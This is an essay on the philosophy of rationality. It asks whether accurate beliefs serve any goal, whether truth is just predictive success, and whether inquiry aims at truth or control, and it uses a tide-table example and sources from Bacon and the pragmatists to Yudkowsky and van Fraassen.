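# Does rationality give maps that serve any goal, and does it seek truth or power?

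## The three questions and the ideas behind them

Philosophers usually divide rationality into two parts. Epistemic rationality means forming and revising beliefs to make them more accurate. Instrumental rationality means choosing the actions that best achieve one's ends, whatever those are. Many writers add that accurate beliefs are useful to anyone for any goal, so a person can improve their picture of the world first and decide what to do with it afterwards. Critics reply that such beliefs are instruments for predicting and controlling things, that calling them "true" adds nothing to calling them "predictive", and that people who work to improve them are seeking power.

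A tide table is a simple example of a map that can serve people with opposing goals. It lists the times and heights of high and low water at one port for each day of the year. Suppose the harbour has a sandbar across its mouth, and the table gives high water at 03:40. A fisherman uses this to plan his crossing in time for the early market, a smuggler to bring in cargo in the dark, and a naval officer to decide when to have a patrol launch waiting.

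### Maps, credences and choices

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the online forum LessWrong, gives a widely read version of the two definitions in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009). He describes epistemic rationality as "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs" and instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values", or "winning" for short. A belief can be true without being certain. Winning also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense, since a person's values can include other people.

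Yudkowsky compares beliefs to a map and the world to the territory. A belief is true when the map matches the territory, a view philosophers call the correspondence theory of truth. If a tide table predicts three metres of water over a sandbar and there is less, the table is wrong, however many people in the harbour trusted it.

We hold most beliefs with some confidence short of certainty, and Bayesian epistemology represents that confidence as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core rules. First, credences must behave like probabilities, so none is negative and those across a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1. Second, when evidence arrives, one should lower the credence in every possibility that conflicts with it to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor until they add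 up to 1 again.

Suppose the fisherman bought his table second-hand with the title page missing, and he gives a credence of 0.5 to its being for his own port and 0.5 to its being for another. If it is for his port, high water will come within seven minutes of the printed time. If it is not, the chance of a match that close is about one in fifty, because high waters come roughly twelve and a half hours apart. His credences are therefore 0.50 for the right table and a match, 0.01 for the wrong table and a lucky match, and 0.49 for the wrong table and no match. He watches the afternoon tide, and it matches. This rules out the last possibility, so he divides the other two credences by their sum, 0.51, and his credence that he has the right table rises to 0.98. A weaker test, which a wrong table would pass half the time, would have raised it only to 0.67. Surprising evidence moves credences further,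 which is why physicists took the bending of starlight at the 1919 eclipse as strong support for Einstein's general relativity.

The rules don't determine the starting credences. After a table has been right on a hundred mornings, one should be more confident that it will be right on the next only if the starting credences were of a suitable kind, and Bayesians disagree about whether anything beyond consistency constrains them. Two careful people with the same evidence can therefore hold somewhat different maps.

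Decision theory supplies the other half. Its orthodox version, expected utility theory, tells an agent to prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability, as Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, put it. For each action one takes every possible state of the world, multiplies its probability by the value of the outcome, and adds up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(state) × U(action, state)

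Suppose crossing the bar at 03:40 is worth 100 to the fisherman if the water is deep enough and −900 if he runs aground, which he will if his tide table is wrong. Waiting for the next tide and missing the market is worth 40. Before the afternoon check, his credence that the table is right is 0.5, so the expected value of crossing is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 900 = −400, and he should wait. After the check, his credence is 0.98, so the expected value is 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 900 = 80, and he should go. The smuggler may have the same table and the same credence of 0.98. For him a safe crossing is worth 1,000, running aground, which means prison, is worth −50,000, and staying at home is worth 0. The expected value of crossing is 0.98 × 1,000 − 0.02 × 50,000 = −20, so he stays at home.

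Yudkowsky grants that doing these calculations in full is computationally intractable for most real problems, and he uses the mathematics as a standard for spotting mistakes. For example, someone who thinks Bill is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz has broken a law of probability, P(A) ≥ P(A and B), whatever their goals are.

### The standard picture and its critics

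In the formula, the probabilities and the utilities are separate terms. Replacing the fisherman's utilities with the smuggler's leaves the credence of 0.98 unchanged. In this standard picture, beliefs and ends are two inputs to action, and what one does with the map is a further question. Yudkowsky holds that the laws of probability are the same for locating a bookcase and for estimating the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head, and that decision theory applies regardless of one's goals. Steele and Stefánsson say the standard view is that beliefs and desires completely determine what an agent does, though they note that some dispute this. Their deliberately minimal account of rationality concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together and sets aside whether the desires are appropriate.

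Even on the friendly side, some philosophers have tied belief closely to action. Frank Ramsey, who helped to found the modern theory of subjective probability in the 1920s, measured a person's degree of belief by what they would be disposed to do because of it. *The Next Swan* quotes his description of a belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". This description leads easily to the question of whether beliefs have any purpose besides guiding action.

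Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, German social theorists who wrote in American exile during the Second World War, took that step and went further. *The Concept of Enlightenment* (1947) begins from Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who wanted knowledge to make humanity the master of nature. They point out that Bacon cared less for "satisfaction, which men call truth" than for "operation", the procedure that works. They accept that such knowledge serves everyone, in factories and on battlefields, including any entrepreneur regardless of origin, but this is part of their complaint. In their view, knowledge becomes available to everyone by leaving out whatever does not bear on use. A shaman addressed a particular wind or snake, whereas a scientist treats a laboratory rabbit as a mere specimen. In the same way, the tide table reduces each morning's sea to one more point on a curve. On this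 reading, "serves all ends" comes to mean "serves every end that consists in managing things", and the tide table is no help to a person who wants something else from the sea.

The second strand of the critique is about truth. The fisherman can test the table only by watching whether the water arrives when the table predicts, because he cannot compare the table with the sea directly. If prediction is the only test anyone can run, then "corresponds to reality" looks like a grander way of saying "predicts well", and talk of truth seems to make a search for control sound nobler than it is.

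Herbert Marcuse, a colleague of Horkheimer and Adorno, questioned the defence that only the smuggler is to blame for how the table is used. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he wrote that scientific management had raised the standard of living and had also produced habits of mind that excused the most oppressive features of the enterprise. He asked whether we could be content to assume that this came only from the way a particular society applied its science.

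The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a gentler version in *On attunement* (2024). He argues that Yudkowsky's kind of rationality has a rich account of how to reach goals but offers very little on which goals to have, beyond the advice not to form them on a mistaken picture of the facts. Desire comes first, then power as the means of realising desire, and then knowledge as a means to power, which makes knowledge "twice secondary". Carlsmith adds that people can also desire knowledge for its own sake, and that this may be the better diagnosis of many rationalists. But the theory doesn't require them to have that desire.

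### Three questions

The quarrel runs together three questions:

1. Are accurate maps portable? That is, does an accurate map help its user whatever the user's ends, and go on helping when the ends change?
2. Does "true" mean "predictive", or does calling a belief true attribute something more to it?
3. Do people who inquire rationally aim at truth or at control?

It is tempting to think that an answer to one carries the others with it. The harbour suggests otherwise.

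Suppose the tide table is fully portable, but its compiler believed that a giant's breathing raises and lowers the sea. The compiler worked out the rhythm from old harbour records and arrived at exactly the figures that a follower of Newton would have printed. The table is just as useful to the fisherman and the naval officer. Whether the compiler had a true theory of the tides depends on what "true" means, and no number of safe crossings can settle that.

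Or suppose that "true" just means "predictive". The tide table is then as true as it can be, but it still doesn't help a swimmer who wants to know how cold the water is, or a villager who must vote on whether to dredge the bar. This definition leaves open whether the table is portable across goals. It also leaves open whether rationality seeks truth or power, because wanting to predict is different from wanting to control. A fisherman can't control the tide, but the table helps him control his boat, and a hydrographer with no boat may simply enjoy seeing the gauge follow the predicted curve.

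Suppose the aim is as bad as the critics fear, and an admiralty paid for the tide table purely to dominate the coast. The table is still right that high water comes at 03:40, and the fisherman can still use it to get his catch to market. The smuggler could have used the table just as well if its compiler had worked from pure curiosity.

### Four meanings of "seeking power"

The charge that rationality seeks power is also several charges, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting the rest.

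The mildest reading is that knowledge gives power, meaning the ability to achieve many different ends. Huenemann's *What Was Francis Bacon Talking About?* (2022) explains this power as success, since "reality punishes ignorance with failure", and adds that knowledge tends to bring social standing as well. For example, a harbour pilot who knows where the sandbar is gets home safely, and other people listen to him. Huenemann also finds a reading of the slogan "knowledge is power" that isn't an accusation, in which knowing is itself a human capacity and is good to exercise whether or not anything comes of it.

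Another charge is that people want knowledge for the sake of power. Thomas Hobbes said so in *De Corpore*, in the phrase *scientia propter potentiam*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’ Philosophy of Science* translates and discusses. He meant it as praise, and counted marking the time and mapping the face of the earth among the benefits. He also thought that knowledge of causes gives more power than prudence, his name for prediction by association. Someone who has watched a thousand tides can predict the next one this way, but small changes in circumstance will make the prediction fail. Horkheimer and Adorno make the same claim about motive without the praise, and extend it from power over nature to power over people. They write that human beings want to learn from nature how to dominate both.

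Another claim, about meaning, is that "truth" refers to nothing beyond power. "Power and knowledge are synonymous", Horkheimer and Adorno write in characterising the Baconian outlook. The power may be predictive power over nature or the social power to get a statement accepted, and these are very different theories. Huenemann illustrates the social one with an imaginary society that honours people for "pure" actions and sometimes imprisons them for impure ones. An outsider would want to know whether purity is a real quality or a device for raising some people and pushing others down, and one can ask the same about knowledge. A tide table is harder for the social theory to explain than most things are, because a boat can run aground even when everyone in authority has approved the stated depth.

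The remaining charge is about behaviour. Agents with almost any goal tend to gather power, even if they don't value it for its own sake, because it helps them achieve that goal. The fisherman, the smuggler and the officer, for example, would all like a faster boat, more money and a better table as means to their different ends. This claim could be true even if "truth" meant correspondence and every scientist worked from curiosity.

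### Which evidence bears on which question

Of the three questions, portability can be treated most exactly. A mathematician can state conditions under which better information never lowers the expected utility of any goal, then work out what goes wrong when a condition fails. Simulations and experiments can test portability in practice by having an agent learn a map while pursuing one goal, then giving it another. Neither method detects what the map-makers never thought to record. Finding those gaps requires studying how people actually do research and whose purposes the resulting knowledge fails to serve. A prior worry is that improving the map may change the goals themselves. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is part of that dispute.

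Whether "true" means "predictive" is mainly a philosophical question. Yudkowsky's *The Useful Idea of Truth*, for example, defends a separate notion of truth. Some hard cases come from history, where a theory made excellent predictions and scientists later judged it false. Anyone who equates truth with prediction has to explain what the scientists discovered.

Yudkowsky's *Why Truth?* distinguishes curiosity from usefulness as motives for inquiry. Experimenters can try to separate the two by offering people or animals information they cannot use and measuring what they will give up to get it. Proofs about which resources are useful for most goals bear on the last of the four charges, but not on motive. Even a clear experimental result would concern only individuals, whose motives can differ from those of the institutions they work for. For example, a hydrographer may compute tides out of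 curiosity while working for an admiralty that wants to command the coast.

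## Arguments over defining truth as predictive power

If a tide table has been right on a hundred mornings, a fisherman will take this as evidence that it is true, and few philosophers would object. Some have gone further and held that being true consists in predicting well or guiding action successfully. People easily confuse the two claims, because on either one the fisherman should test the table by watching the water. The claims differ over a theory of the tides that has a perfect record and will keep it forever. Such a theory could still be false, however unlikely that is, if prediction is our evidence for truth, but it would be true by definition if predicting well is what being true consists in.

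### Bacon on truth and usefulness

Horkheimer and Adorno treated Francis Bacon as a founder of the second view, and some of his sentences do sound like it. In *Novum Organum* (1620), he wrote that "human knowledge and human power meet in one". His reason was that someone who doesn't know the cause of a thing can't produce it. This makes knowledge a condition of power, but it doesn't define truth.

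A later passage comes closer. Bacon imagines a man who wants to give silver the yellow colour of gold. The man wants a rule that never fails, doesn't tie him to one set of tools or materials, and is easier to carry out than the task itself. Bacon thought the man would find such a rule only by discovering the "form" of yellowness, a law by which the colour is present wherever the form is and absent everywhere else. The instructions for making something yellow would then be the same statement as the account of what yellowness is. Bacon concluded that "what in operation is most useful, that in knowledge is most true".

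Bacon comes closest to defining truth as usefulness in a sentence whose standard English translation is doubtful: "truth, therefore, and utility are here the very same things". James Spedding, his Victorian editor, conceded in a footnote that the Latin words, *ipsissimae res*, cannot properly mean this, though he thought Bacon must have intended it. The words more naturally mean "the very things themselves", which would make Bacon's point that things as they really are give us both truth and usefulness.

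The rest of the passage fits the second reading better. Bacon is answering people who think contemplating truth is loftier than producing useful works. He says he agrees, because he is building "a true model of the world, such as it is in fact". He also values works more "as pledges of truth" than for the comforts they bring, and a pledge guarantees something other than itself. Elsewhere he ranks seeing things as they are above all the fruits of invention, just as light is finer to behold than any of its uses. He also allows for knowledge that brings no control. Nobody can act on the heavenly bodies, he says, but we can still ask whether it is the earth or the heavens that "really revolves" each day.

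Some scholars nevertheless read Bacon as a pragmatist. Cameron (1974), in *Francis Bacon and the Pragmatic Theory of Forms*, argues that for Bacon only matter exists, so a form is a rule for getting matter to do something rather than a further thing in nature to be described. Cameron reports that the teacher who introduced him to Bacon disagreed totally with this thesis. Even if Cameron is right about forms, a rule for yellowing silver works only if silver behaves as the rule implies. *Francis Bacon and His Fate in the History and Philosophy of Science* (Rusu, 2021) reviews the work of the historian Paolo Rossi, who also rejected the idea that Bacon wanted inquiry for utility alone. In his text, Bacon mostly treats successful works as evidence that a belief is true.

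### Peirce and James

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American logician and working scientist, made the first careful attempt to explain truth through inquiry. In "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878), he proposed clarifying any concept by asking what practical effects we expect its object to have. To call a diamond hard, for example, is to say that most other things won't scratch it. He then applied this rule to truth and concluded that we should expect everyone who investigates a matter for long enough to end up agreeing on the true belief about it. As an example, he cited astronomers and physicists who measured the speed of light by quite different methods. Their results differed at first but drew together as each method improved.

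Peirce's definition is much stricter than "predicts well so far". A belief that passes every test today may fail one next century, in which case it was never true. Peirce also thought that investigators converge because real things affect their senses and don't depend on what anyone thinks of them.

Hilary Putnam later developed a similar view, using an example that isolates the disagreement. *Why Is It Rational to Believe Scientific Theories Are True?* (Sankey, 2006) explains that Putnam imagined the theory science would reach at the ideal limit of inquiry, one that is complete, consistent, simple and beautiful, and predicts every observation correctly. If truth is correspondence, this theory might still be false. Putnam thought it made no sense that such a theory could be false, and he proposed that truth is an idealised form of rational acceptability.

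Putnam's proposal is attractive because anyone who separates truth from prediction has to explain why predictive success is a guide to truth. Sankey describes how Imre Lakatos raised this problem with Karl Popper, who held that science advances by putting theories to severe tests. Lakatos said that Popper needed a principle linking survival in tests to closeness to the truth, since otherwise science was only a game with strict rules. Popper did offer something like this in a footnote. He argued that Einstein's theory correctly predicted very precise measurements that earlier theories had not, which would be a highly improbable coincidence if there were no truth in it. But his argument assumes that the world is more like what modern theories describe than what older ones described. Putnam doesn't need this assumption because he defines truth in terms of predictive power.

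William James, Peirce's friend, gave the boldest version. In *Pragmatism* (1907) he called the true "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". He meant in the long run and on the whole, since a belief that suits today's experience may not suit tomorrow's. His example is a starving man lost in the woods who finds what looks like a cow path and thinks it leads to a house. If he follows the path and reaches the house, he has verified the thought. James said that calling the thought useful because it is true means the same as calling it true because it is useful. We never check most of our beliefs this way. James compared them to banknotes, which circulate as long as nobody refuses them and someone, somewhere, could exchange them for cash.

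James counted more than prediction as "working". He wrote that the hypothesis of God is true if it works satisfactorily in the widest sense of the word, which for him included giving consolation. A critic who equates truth with predictive power over nature is therefore making a narrower claim than James did, and one that is harder to refute.

### Success semantics

Frank Ramsey connected truth with success more precisely in "Facts and Propositions" (1927). He imagined a chicken that has learned to avoid a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that we could therefore say the chicken believes they are poisonous, and that its belief is true if they are.

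J. T. Whyte turned this into a general theory in "Success Semantics" (1990). Let B be a belief, D a desire, and A(B, D) the action that the two together would cause. Then:

B is true if and only if C, where C is the condition that guarantees, for every desire D, that A(B, D) fulfils D.

Suppose the fisherman believes that there will be three metres of water over the bar at 03:40. He wants to reach the market, so he crosses, and he succeeds. His boat needs only a metre and a half of water, so his success would also fit a belief that the water is two metres deep. The formula therefore includes what other people would do with the same belief. A captain whose ship needs 2.8 metres would also cross. The smuggler, who wants to hide a float half a metre below the surface, would tie it to the bottom with two and a half metres of rope. If the water is two metres deep, the captain runs aground. If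 it is four metres deep, the float sits too low for the smuggler to find. They all succeed only if the water is three metres deep, so the formula defines the belief as the belief that it is three metres deep.

This theory needs many different ends to determine what a single belief is about, and it makes usefulness for all of them part of what truth means. But a true belief guarantees success only if the other beliefs behind the action are also true. The fisherman who is right about the depth will still sink if he is wrong about the state of his hull. The usual solution is to consider all the beliefs behind an action together and say that the action will succeed if they are all true. A drifting log that he has no belief about can still stop him, so the solution also needs a clause ruling out unforeseen obstacles. That clause is difficult to write without simply saying "provided nothing prevents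 success".

Whyte's condition C is a fact about the water. The fisherman could get across safely with a false belief, say if the depth were only two metres, and he could hold a true belief all his life without acting on it. So success semantics uses successful action to explain which state of the world a belief represents, and the world determines whether the belief is true. A correspondence theorist can accept all of this.

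### Predicting experience

Gordon Worley, a writer on LessWrong, argues against the correspondence theory in *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*. Worley says that calling a map true because it matches the territory assumes that there is a territory. This assumption comes before any standard of truth, so nothing can have shown it to be true. Experience is different because we can't avoid relying on it. Even people who suspect that they are psychotic or living in a simulation came to suspect it through their senses. Worley therefore proposes that beliefs are true to the extent that they predict what we experience. The map becomes a set of predictions and the territory becomes experience. Worley has also argued that we must choose a criterion of truth because it serves some purpose, since we don't reliably know which criterion is right.

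Other participants in the forum's debates argue more bluntly that prediction is the only test anyone can run. One critic offered the counterexample of a surveyor who walks the coast, measures it and writes down what she finds. The critic argued that she predicts nothing, and that the map's predictive accuracy is a side effect of her care. A defender replied that a surveyor could do all of this inside a simulation.

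That reply is a good argument for scepticism, but it doesn't support defining truth as predictive power. In the simulated case, the surveyor's predictions never fail, but her belief that she is mapping a coast is false. Anyone who can make sense of the case has already distinguished truth from prediction. The example instead supports the claim that prediction is our only evidence.

Worley's appeal to simplicity has a similar difficulty. Worley says we should drop the assumption of an external world because every extra assumption makes us more likely to be mistaken. But if this assumption makes no difference to what we experience, it can't make our predictions worse, so on Worley's definition it can't make our beliefs less true. The warning makes sense only if a belief can be wrong in a way we could never detect through experience. Worley also argues that thinking in terms of a separate territory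 leads people to confuse their models with reality. This argument is consistent with the definition, but it is about people's habits, and someone could accept it and still think that truth is correspondence.

Yudkowsky's *The Useful Idea of Truth* answers people who say they understand "falsifiable" but not "true". He says his beliefs determine his experimental predictions, but only reality determines his experimental results. A man who is sure he can fly may step off a cliff expecting to be safe, but he will still fall. Because predictions and results sometimes conflict, we need different names for what determines them, and Yudkowsky uses "belief" and "reality". He thinks most children grasp this distinction at about four. In one test, children see Sally hide a marble in a basket and leave the room, and then see Anne move it to a box. Younger children expect Sally to look in the box, while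 older ones expect her to look in the basket because they can keep track of her belief separately from the marble.

Yudkowsky also considers the suspicion that people use the word "true" as a weapon. When I call your belief false, I can only compare my picture of your belief with my picture of the world, so perhaps I am just claiming authority over you. He answers by tracing how someone finds out that their shoelace is untied. Sunlight bounces off the lace and enters the eye, where it changes the shape of a molecule. This triggers a nerve signal, and the brain revises its belief even if it had expected a tied lace. The comparison happens inside a head, but something outside the head has influenced the result.

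One might still do without the word "true". Instead of "Jane believes the sky is blue, and that's true", we can say "Jane believes the sky is blue; also, the sky is blue". Yudkowsky accepts that this works in every particular case, and that even an isolated AI could get along day to day like this. But he thinks we need the general concept to state rules about all maps at once, such as that nobody draws an accurate map of a city by sitting at home with their eyes closed. A thinker who wants to improve their methods needs rules like this.

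Worley could accept much of Yudkowsky's answer by replacing "reality determines my results" with "my results are what I experience". Their views differ most clearly on claims that will never be checked against a result.

### Testing the definition

The compiler from the first section, who thinks that a giant's breathing moves the sea, prints the same tide table as a follower of Newton. A supporter of the predictive definition needn't call both theories true, because they make different predictions about what a diver would find. A harder test needs two theories that agree about everything anyone could observe. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, gives an example from Newton in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton believed that the centre of the solar system was at rest in absolute space. Suppose a rival says that it is drifting through absolute space at a constant velocity v. Newton's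 law relates force to acceleration, F = ma, and adding a constant velocity to every body leaves every acceleration unchanged:

d(u + v)/dt = du/dt

The distances between bodies and their relative speeds are also unchanged, so no observation can favour either theory. Yet they contradict each other.

If truth is predictive success, both theories are equally true, but they contradict each other, so they can't both be true. Someone who defines truth this way may reply that the two are one theory in two notations. That is quite plausible here, since most physicists now reject absolute space. It is less plausible for one of Yudkowsky's examples, in which a chocolate cake forms at the centre of the Sun in 2008 and immediately dissolves. "There was a cake" and "there was no cake" predict the same experiences for everyone on Earth, but they don't mean the same thing. A defender of the definition may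 add that when two theories predict equally well, the simpler one is true. But then truth is no longer predictive power alone, and we need a reason to think that simplicity makes a theory true and not just sensible to believe.

Claims about the past raise a similar problem. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head on the morning he died, and no trace of the number is likely to survive. A belief that it was even predicts nothing we will experience. Peirce discussed such forgotten facts and answered that we can't be sure inquiry would fail to recover them if it went on long enough. This is a hope about inquiry, and it seems odd that whether Caesar had an even number of hairs should depend on it.

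Things too far away to observe are another example. Yudkowsky imagines sending a photon into the void between galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, the photon will eventually be so far away that nothing it does could ever affect us. The claim that it still exists at that point has no experimental consequences. Yudkowsky still thinks the claim is true and could matter. If we planned to send a ship of colonists to a distant cluster of galaxies, we would want to know whether they would still exist after they passed out of reach.

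Someone who defines truth as predictive power might reply that a belief is true if it *would* predict the experiences of someone in the right place, such as a passenger on the ship or a barber in ancient Rome. This wider definition gives the expected answers, but it relies on facts about what people would have experienced. The natural explanation of why a barber would have counted an even number of hairs is that there was an even number to count.

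A commenter on Worley's essay made the same point with the Game of Life, a mathematical grid in which simple rules switch each cell on or off at every step. In a large enough grid, some patterns of cells could work as computers, and perhaps as observers. A list of N² ones and zeros completely describes an N × N grid at any moment. The grid's inhabitants could never compile this list, but they could still be confident that it obeys the rules. Worley replied that only someone outside the grid can see it in full, and that the inhabitants are just inferring from their own experience. This is correct about what they can know, but it doesn't follow that a cell they will never detect is neither on nor off.

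A mathematical example is cleaner because it involves no distant places or lost records. The claims "there are infinitely many primes" and "there is a largest prime, but it is too large for anyone ever to reach" both agree with every calculation that anyone will carry out by looking for primes, yet Euclid proved the first and so refuted the second. Someone who defines truth as predictive power can say that the first claim predicts what mathematicians will find when they check the proof. But if mathematicians all made the same mistake in checking a bad proof, that kind of prediction would come true without making the theorem true.

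Some predictions also come true because people believe them. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that collapses after a rumour that it is insolvent, because the depositors all rush to withdraw their money. Depositors who believed the rumour on Monday expected to lose their savings, and by Friday they had lost them. Their belief that the bank was insolvent on Monday was false, but it predicted their experience very well. The correspondence theory easily separates this false belief from the true prediction that the bank would fail that week. A predictive definition of truth needs a way to discount predictions that succeed by changing the world.

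If having true beliefs just means predicting one's experience, then a person can acquire truth by gaining control, which matters for the charge that rationality seeks power. Someone who shuts himself in a dark, silent room will predict his sensations almost perfectly. So will a tyrant who makes everyone behave in the same way each day. Both have made their experience easier to predict but have learned very little. Someone who defines truth as predictive power could exclude both cases by requiring a belief to succeed across many situations that the believer hasn't arranged. We would require the same thing if we treated prediction as evidence of truth and wanted to make sure it wasn't misleading.

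Alan Musgrave, a New Zealand philosopher, found a way to state the general problem in three lines. Sankey sets out his argument, which Musgrave aimed at the theory that truth is whatever it is right to believe. With predictive success in that place it runs as follows:

1. Necessarily, "electrons exist" is true if and only if believing it predicts experience well.
2. "Electrons exist" is true if and only if electrons exist.
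3. So, necessarily, electrons exist if and only if believing in them predicts experience well.

The second line is an instance of a schema from the logician Alfred Tarski, and almost everyone accepts it. The conclusion makes the existence of electrons depend on the usefulness of a belief. Worley might not object, having argued that we can't make sense of a world apart from all observers. But someone who thinks the Moon raised tides long before anyone existed to predict them has to reject the first line.

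### The regress

If "true" means "predicts well", then saying it is true that a theory predicts well means that the belief "the theory predicts well" itself predicts well. The same question then arises about that belief, and so on without end. The problem is worse if "true" means "useful", because then "the theory is useful" is true whenever it is useful to believe it. A navy might find it very useful for its sailors to believe that its charts were useful, even if the charts were bad.

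An endless series can be harmless. On the correspondence theory, if it is true that high water comes at 03:40, then it is true that this is true, and so on, and every step holds because of a single fact about the sea. The predictive definition's series can be harmless in the same way if it stops at a plain fact, such as the fisherman having seen the water rise at 03:40. But then at least one claim, the claim about what he saw, is true because things happened as it says, which is correspondence, with experience as the territory.

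A commenter raised nearly this objection, asking Worley why the proposal wasn't just a correspondence theory in which reality is experience and the matching relation is prediction. Worley conceded the resemblance but denied that there is any firm ground to compare beliefs with. On this view, each prediction rests on further predictions, until we reach starting assumptions that we can't justify. That may well describe our position as thinkers, since nobody can justify everything, but it still requires a fact about whether a prediction succeeded.

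### Russell's objections and James's replies

Bertrand Russell's best argument in his 1908 review of James's *Pragmatism* was about a library catalogue. We can find out whether the library has a certain book by looking in the catalogue. But even if the catalogue lists every book in the library and no others, when we say that the book is in the library, we don't mean that it is in the catalogue. Russell thought that James had confused a criterion of truth with the meaning of truth. His argument applies just as well to prediction, because even if predictive success were a perfect test of truth, it still wouldn't be what we mean by "true".

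Russell also doubted that usefulness was a good criterion of truth. He said it is easier to find out whether popes have always been infallible than whether the effects of believing them infallible are good on the whole. A third objection was about what people mean when they call a belief true. If "it is true that other people exist" just means "it is useful to believe that other people exist", then anyone who believes one believes the other. But a man who is lonely because he doubts that other people exist can accept that believing in them would be useful and still doubt that they exist.

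James replied in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909) that good consequences are the underlying motive for having beliefs at all. He said he had never offered them as the content of a belief, or as the premise from which a person should infer it. The lonely man believes in other people without needing to think about whether the belief is useful. James also insisted that pragmatists start from a reality independent of the believer, and that a belief has to agree with it to count as true. He held that this agreement consists in the idea leading us successfully to the thing it is about, as the thought of the house leads the man out of the woods.

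John Dewey, the third of the major American pragmatists, defended a narrower idea of "working". In a 1941 reply to Russell, he said that he had never meant just any pleasant result, only consequences that settle the specific problem under inquiry. A comforting belief about the depth of the bar does not settle what the depth is. Dewey preferred the term "warranted assertibility" for what a good inquiry entitles us to say.

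These replies answer Russell's objection about other people and most of his objection about popes, but they require a large concession. If beliefs have to agree with an independent reality, and usefulness is our motive for wanting them to, then "true" and "useful" no longer mean the same thing. The library argument also applies to Dewey's narrower test, because an inquirer can be fully entitled to assert something that turns out to be false.

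### Constructive empiricism

Van Fraassen showed, with a position he called constructive empiricism, that someone can value prediction highly without redefining truth. Scientific realists hold that science aims to give a literally true account of the world, including the parts we can't observe. Van Fraassen holds that science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they say about observable things is true. On his view, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing oneself to working with it, but doesn't require believing what it says about unobservable things.

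Van Fraassen uses "true" in its ordinary sense, so a theory of electrons is true only if electrons exist. He thinks a scientist can do science perfectly well without deciding whether they do. In the same way, a physicist can use all of Newton's mechanics without any opinion on whether the solar system is at rest in absolute space.

Empirical adequacy also requires more than a good record so far, because it covers everything observable, past and future, whether or not anyone observes it. In van Fraassen's sense, a thing is observable if people could perceive it unaided under the right conditions. The moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut could fly there and look at them. An electron isn't observable, even though it leaves a visible track in a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which droplets form along a particle's path. The compiler's giant would be observable, so a theory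 that puts a giant under a sea where there is none isn't empirically adequate, even if its tide tables are accurate.

Critics have mostly attacked this boundary. Nobody watched the tide come in on an uninhabited island last night, and nobody has seen an electron, so in both cases we reason from what we have observed to what we haven't. Critics ask why one inference should be more respectable than the other. Van Fraassen answers that the belief that a theory is empirically adequate can already be refuted by anything we could observe, and that believing the whole theory means asserting more without risking any further test. Realists reply that the existence of electrons would explain why the predictions succeed, and that we accept such explanations everywhere else, as when we hear scratching behind a wall and conclude that there is a mouse. Van Fraassen points out that a mouse is observable,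 so believing that there is a mouse is equivalent to believing that everything observable is as if there were one.

Musgrave found a subtler problem. To apply the boundary, a constructive empiricist has to believe that electrons are unobservable, but this is itself a claim about electrons, so apparently he should leave it undecided. Van Fraassen replied that a theory in which electrons are unobservable would not be empirically adequate if electrons existed and people could observe them. Anyone who believes the theory is empirically adequate is therefore committed to believing that electrons are unobservable if they exist, and van Fraassen thinks this is enough.

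Realists and constructive empiricists thus disagree about how much we are justified in believing when a theory predicts successfully. The history of science matters here because some theories that predicted very well turned out to be false. Neither side has to say that those theories were once true.

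## Arguments over whether we should believe the truth only because it is useful

Even if truth is something more than success, success might be our only reason to care about it. William James came close to this position when he told Bertrand Russell that good consequences are our motive for having beliefs. The developed view, now called epistemic instrumentalism, holds that our reasons to believe what the evidence supports come from the goals that such belief serves. An instrumentalist can agree that the sea makes the tide table true or false, and still hold that the fisherman ought to trust a well-tested table because he wants to get home alive.

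The view seems to follow from the standard picture, in which beliefs and goals are separate inputs to action. The fisherman has a reason to cross the bar only because he wants to sell his fish. Improving his beliefs also takes effort, and in expected utility theory only the utility term can justify that effort. Joe Carlsmith could therefore describe knowledge in such a theory as a means to power, which is itself a means to something else.

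But the standard picture doesn't strictly imply instrumentalism. The fisherman's hopes for the market didn't affect the calculation of his credence, so one can hold that the rules for credences bind him whatever he wants. The instrumentalist accepts the calculation but says the fisherman has a reason to respect the result only because doing so is useful.

### Kelly's objection

The American philosopher Thomas Kelly attacked instrumentalism in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality: A Critique* (2003). He pointed out that a person who doesn't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed has no reason to look it up. But if she comes across strong evidence that he was, she has a strong reason to believe it, even though the belief serves none of her goals. So what we should believe once we have the evidence doesn't seem to depend on our goals, though they may determine which evidence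 we should look for.

People would rather not know some truths, such as the ending of a film they plan to see. If a friend blurts out the ending, they have a reason to believe him, even though believing him spoils the film. *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* (Willoughby, 2022) discusses a similar case in which Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and a colleague tells him that a certain character dies. Max can complain about being told, but he can't sensibly say that he has no reason to think the character is dead.

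If all reasons for belief came from goals, these people would have no reason to believe what they have just learned. But they do, so some reasons for belief must come from elsewhere. Philosophers call this the too-few-reasons objection. Kelly also stressed that evidence has the same force for people with different goals. A smuggler and a naval officer who read the same tide gauge have the same reason to believe what it shows.

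### Looking for the missing goal

An instrumentalist might reply that everyone has a general goal of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods, and that Max's unwelcome belief serves it. Worsnip, in *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, doubts that most people have this goal, because anyone who had it would have a reason to go out and count the unicycles in Mexico City.

Particular goals, such as finding out when a café opens, do not lead to this result, and they explain why people investigate some questions and ignore others. But suppose someone with no interest in unicycles comes across strong evidence that Mexico City has 5,327 of them. She now has a reason to believe it, and none of her particular goals explains why.

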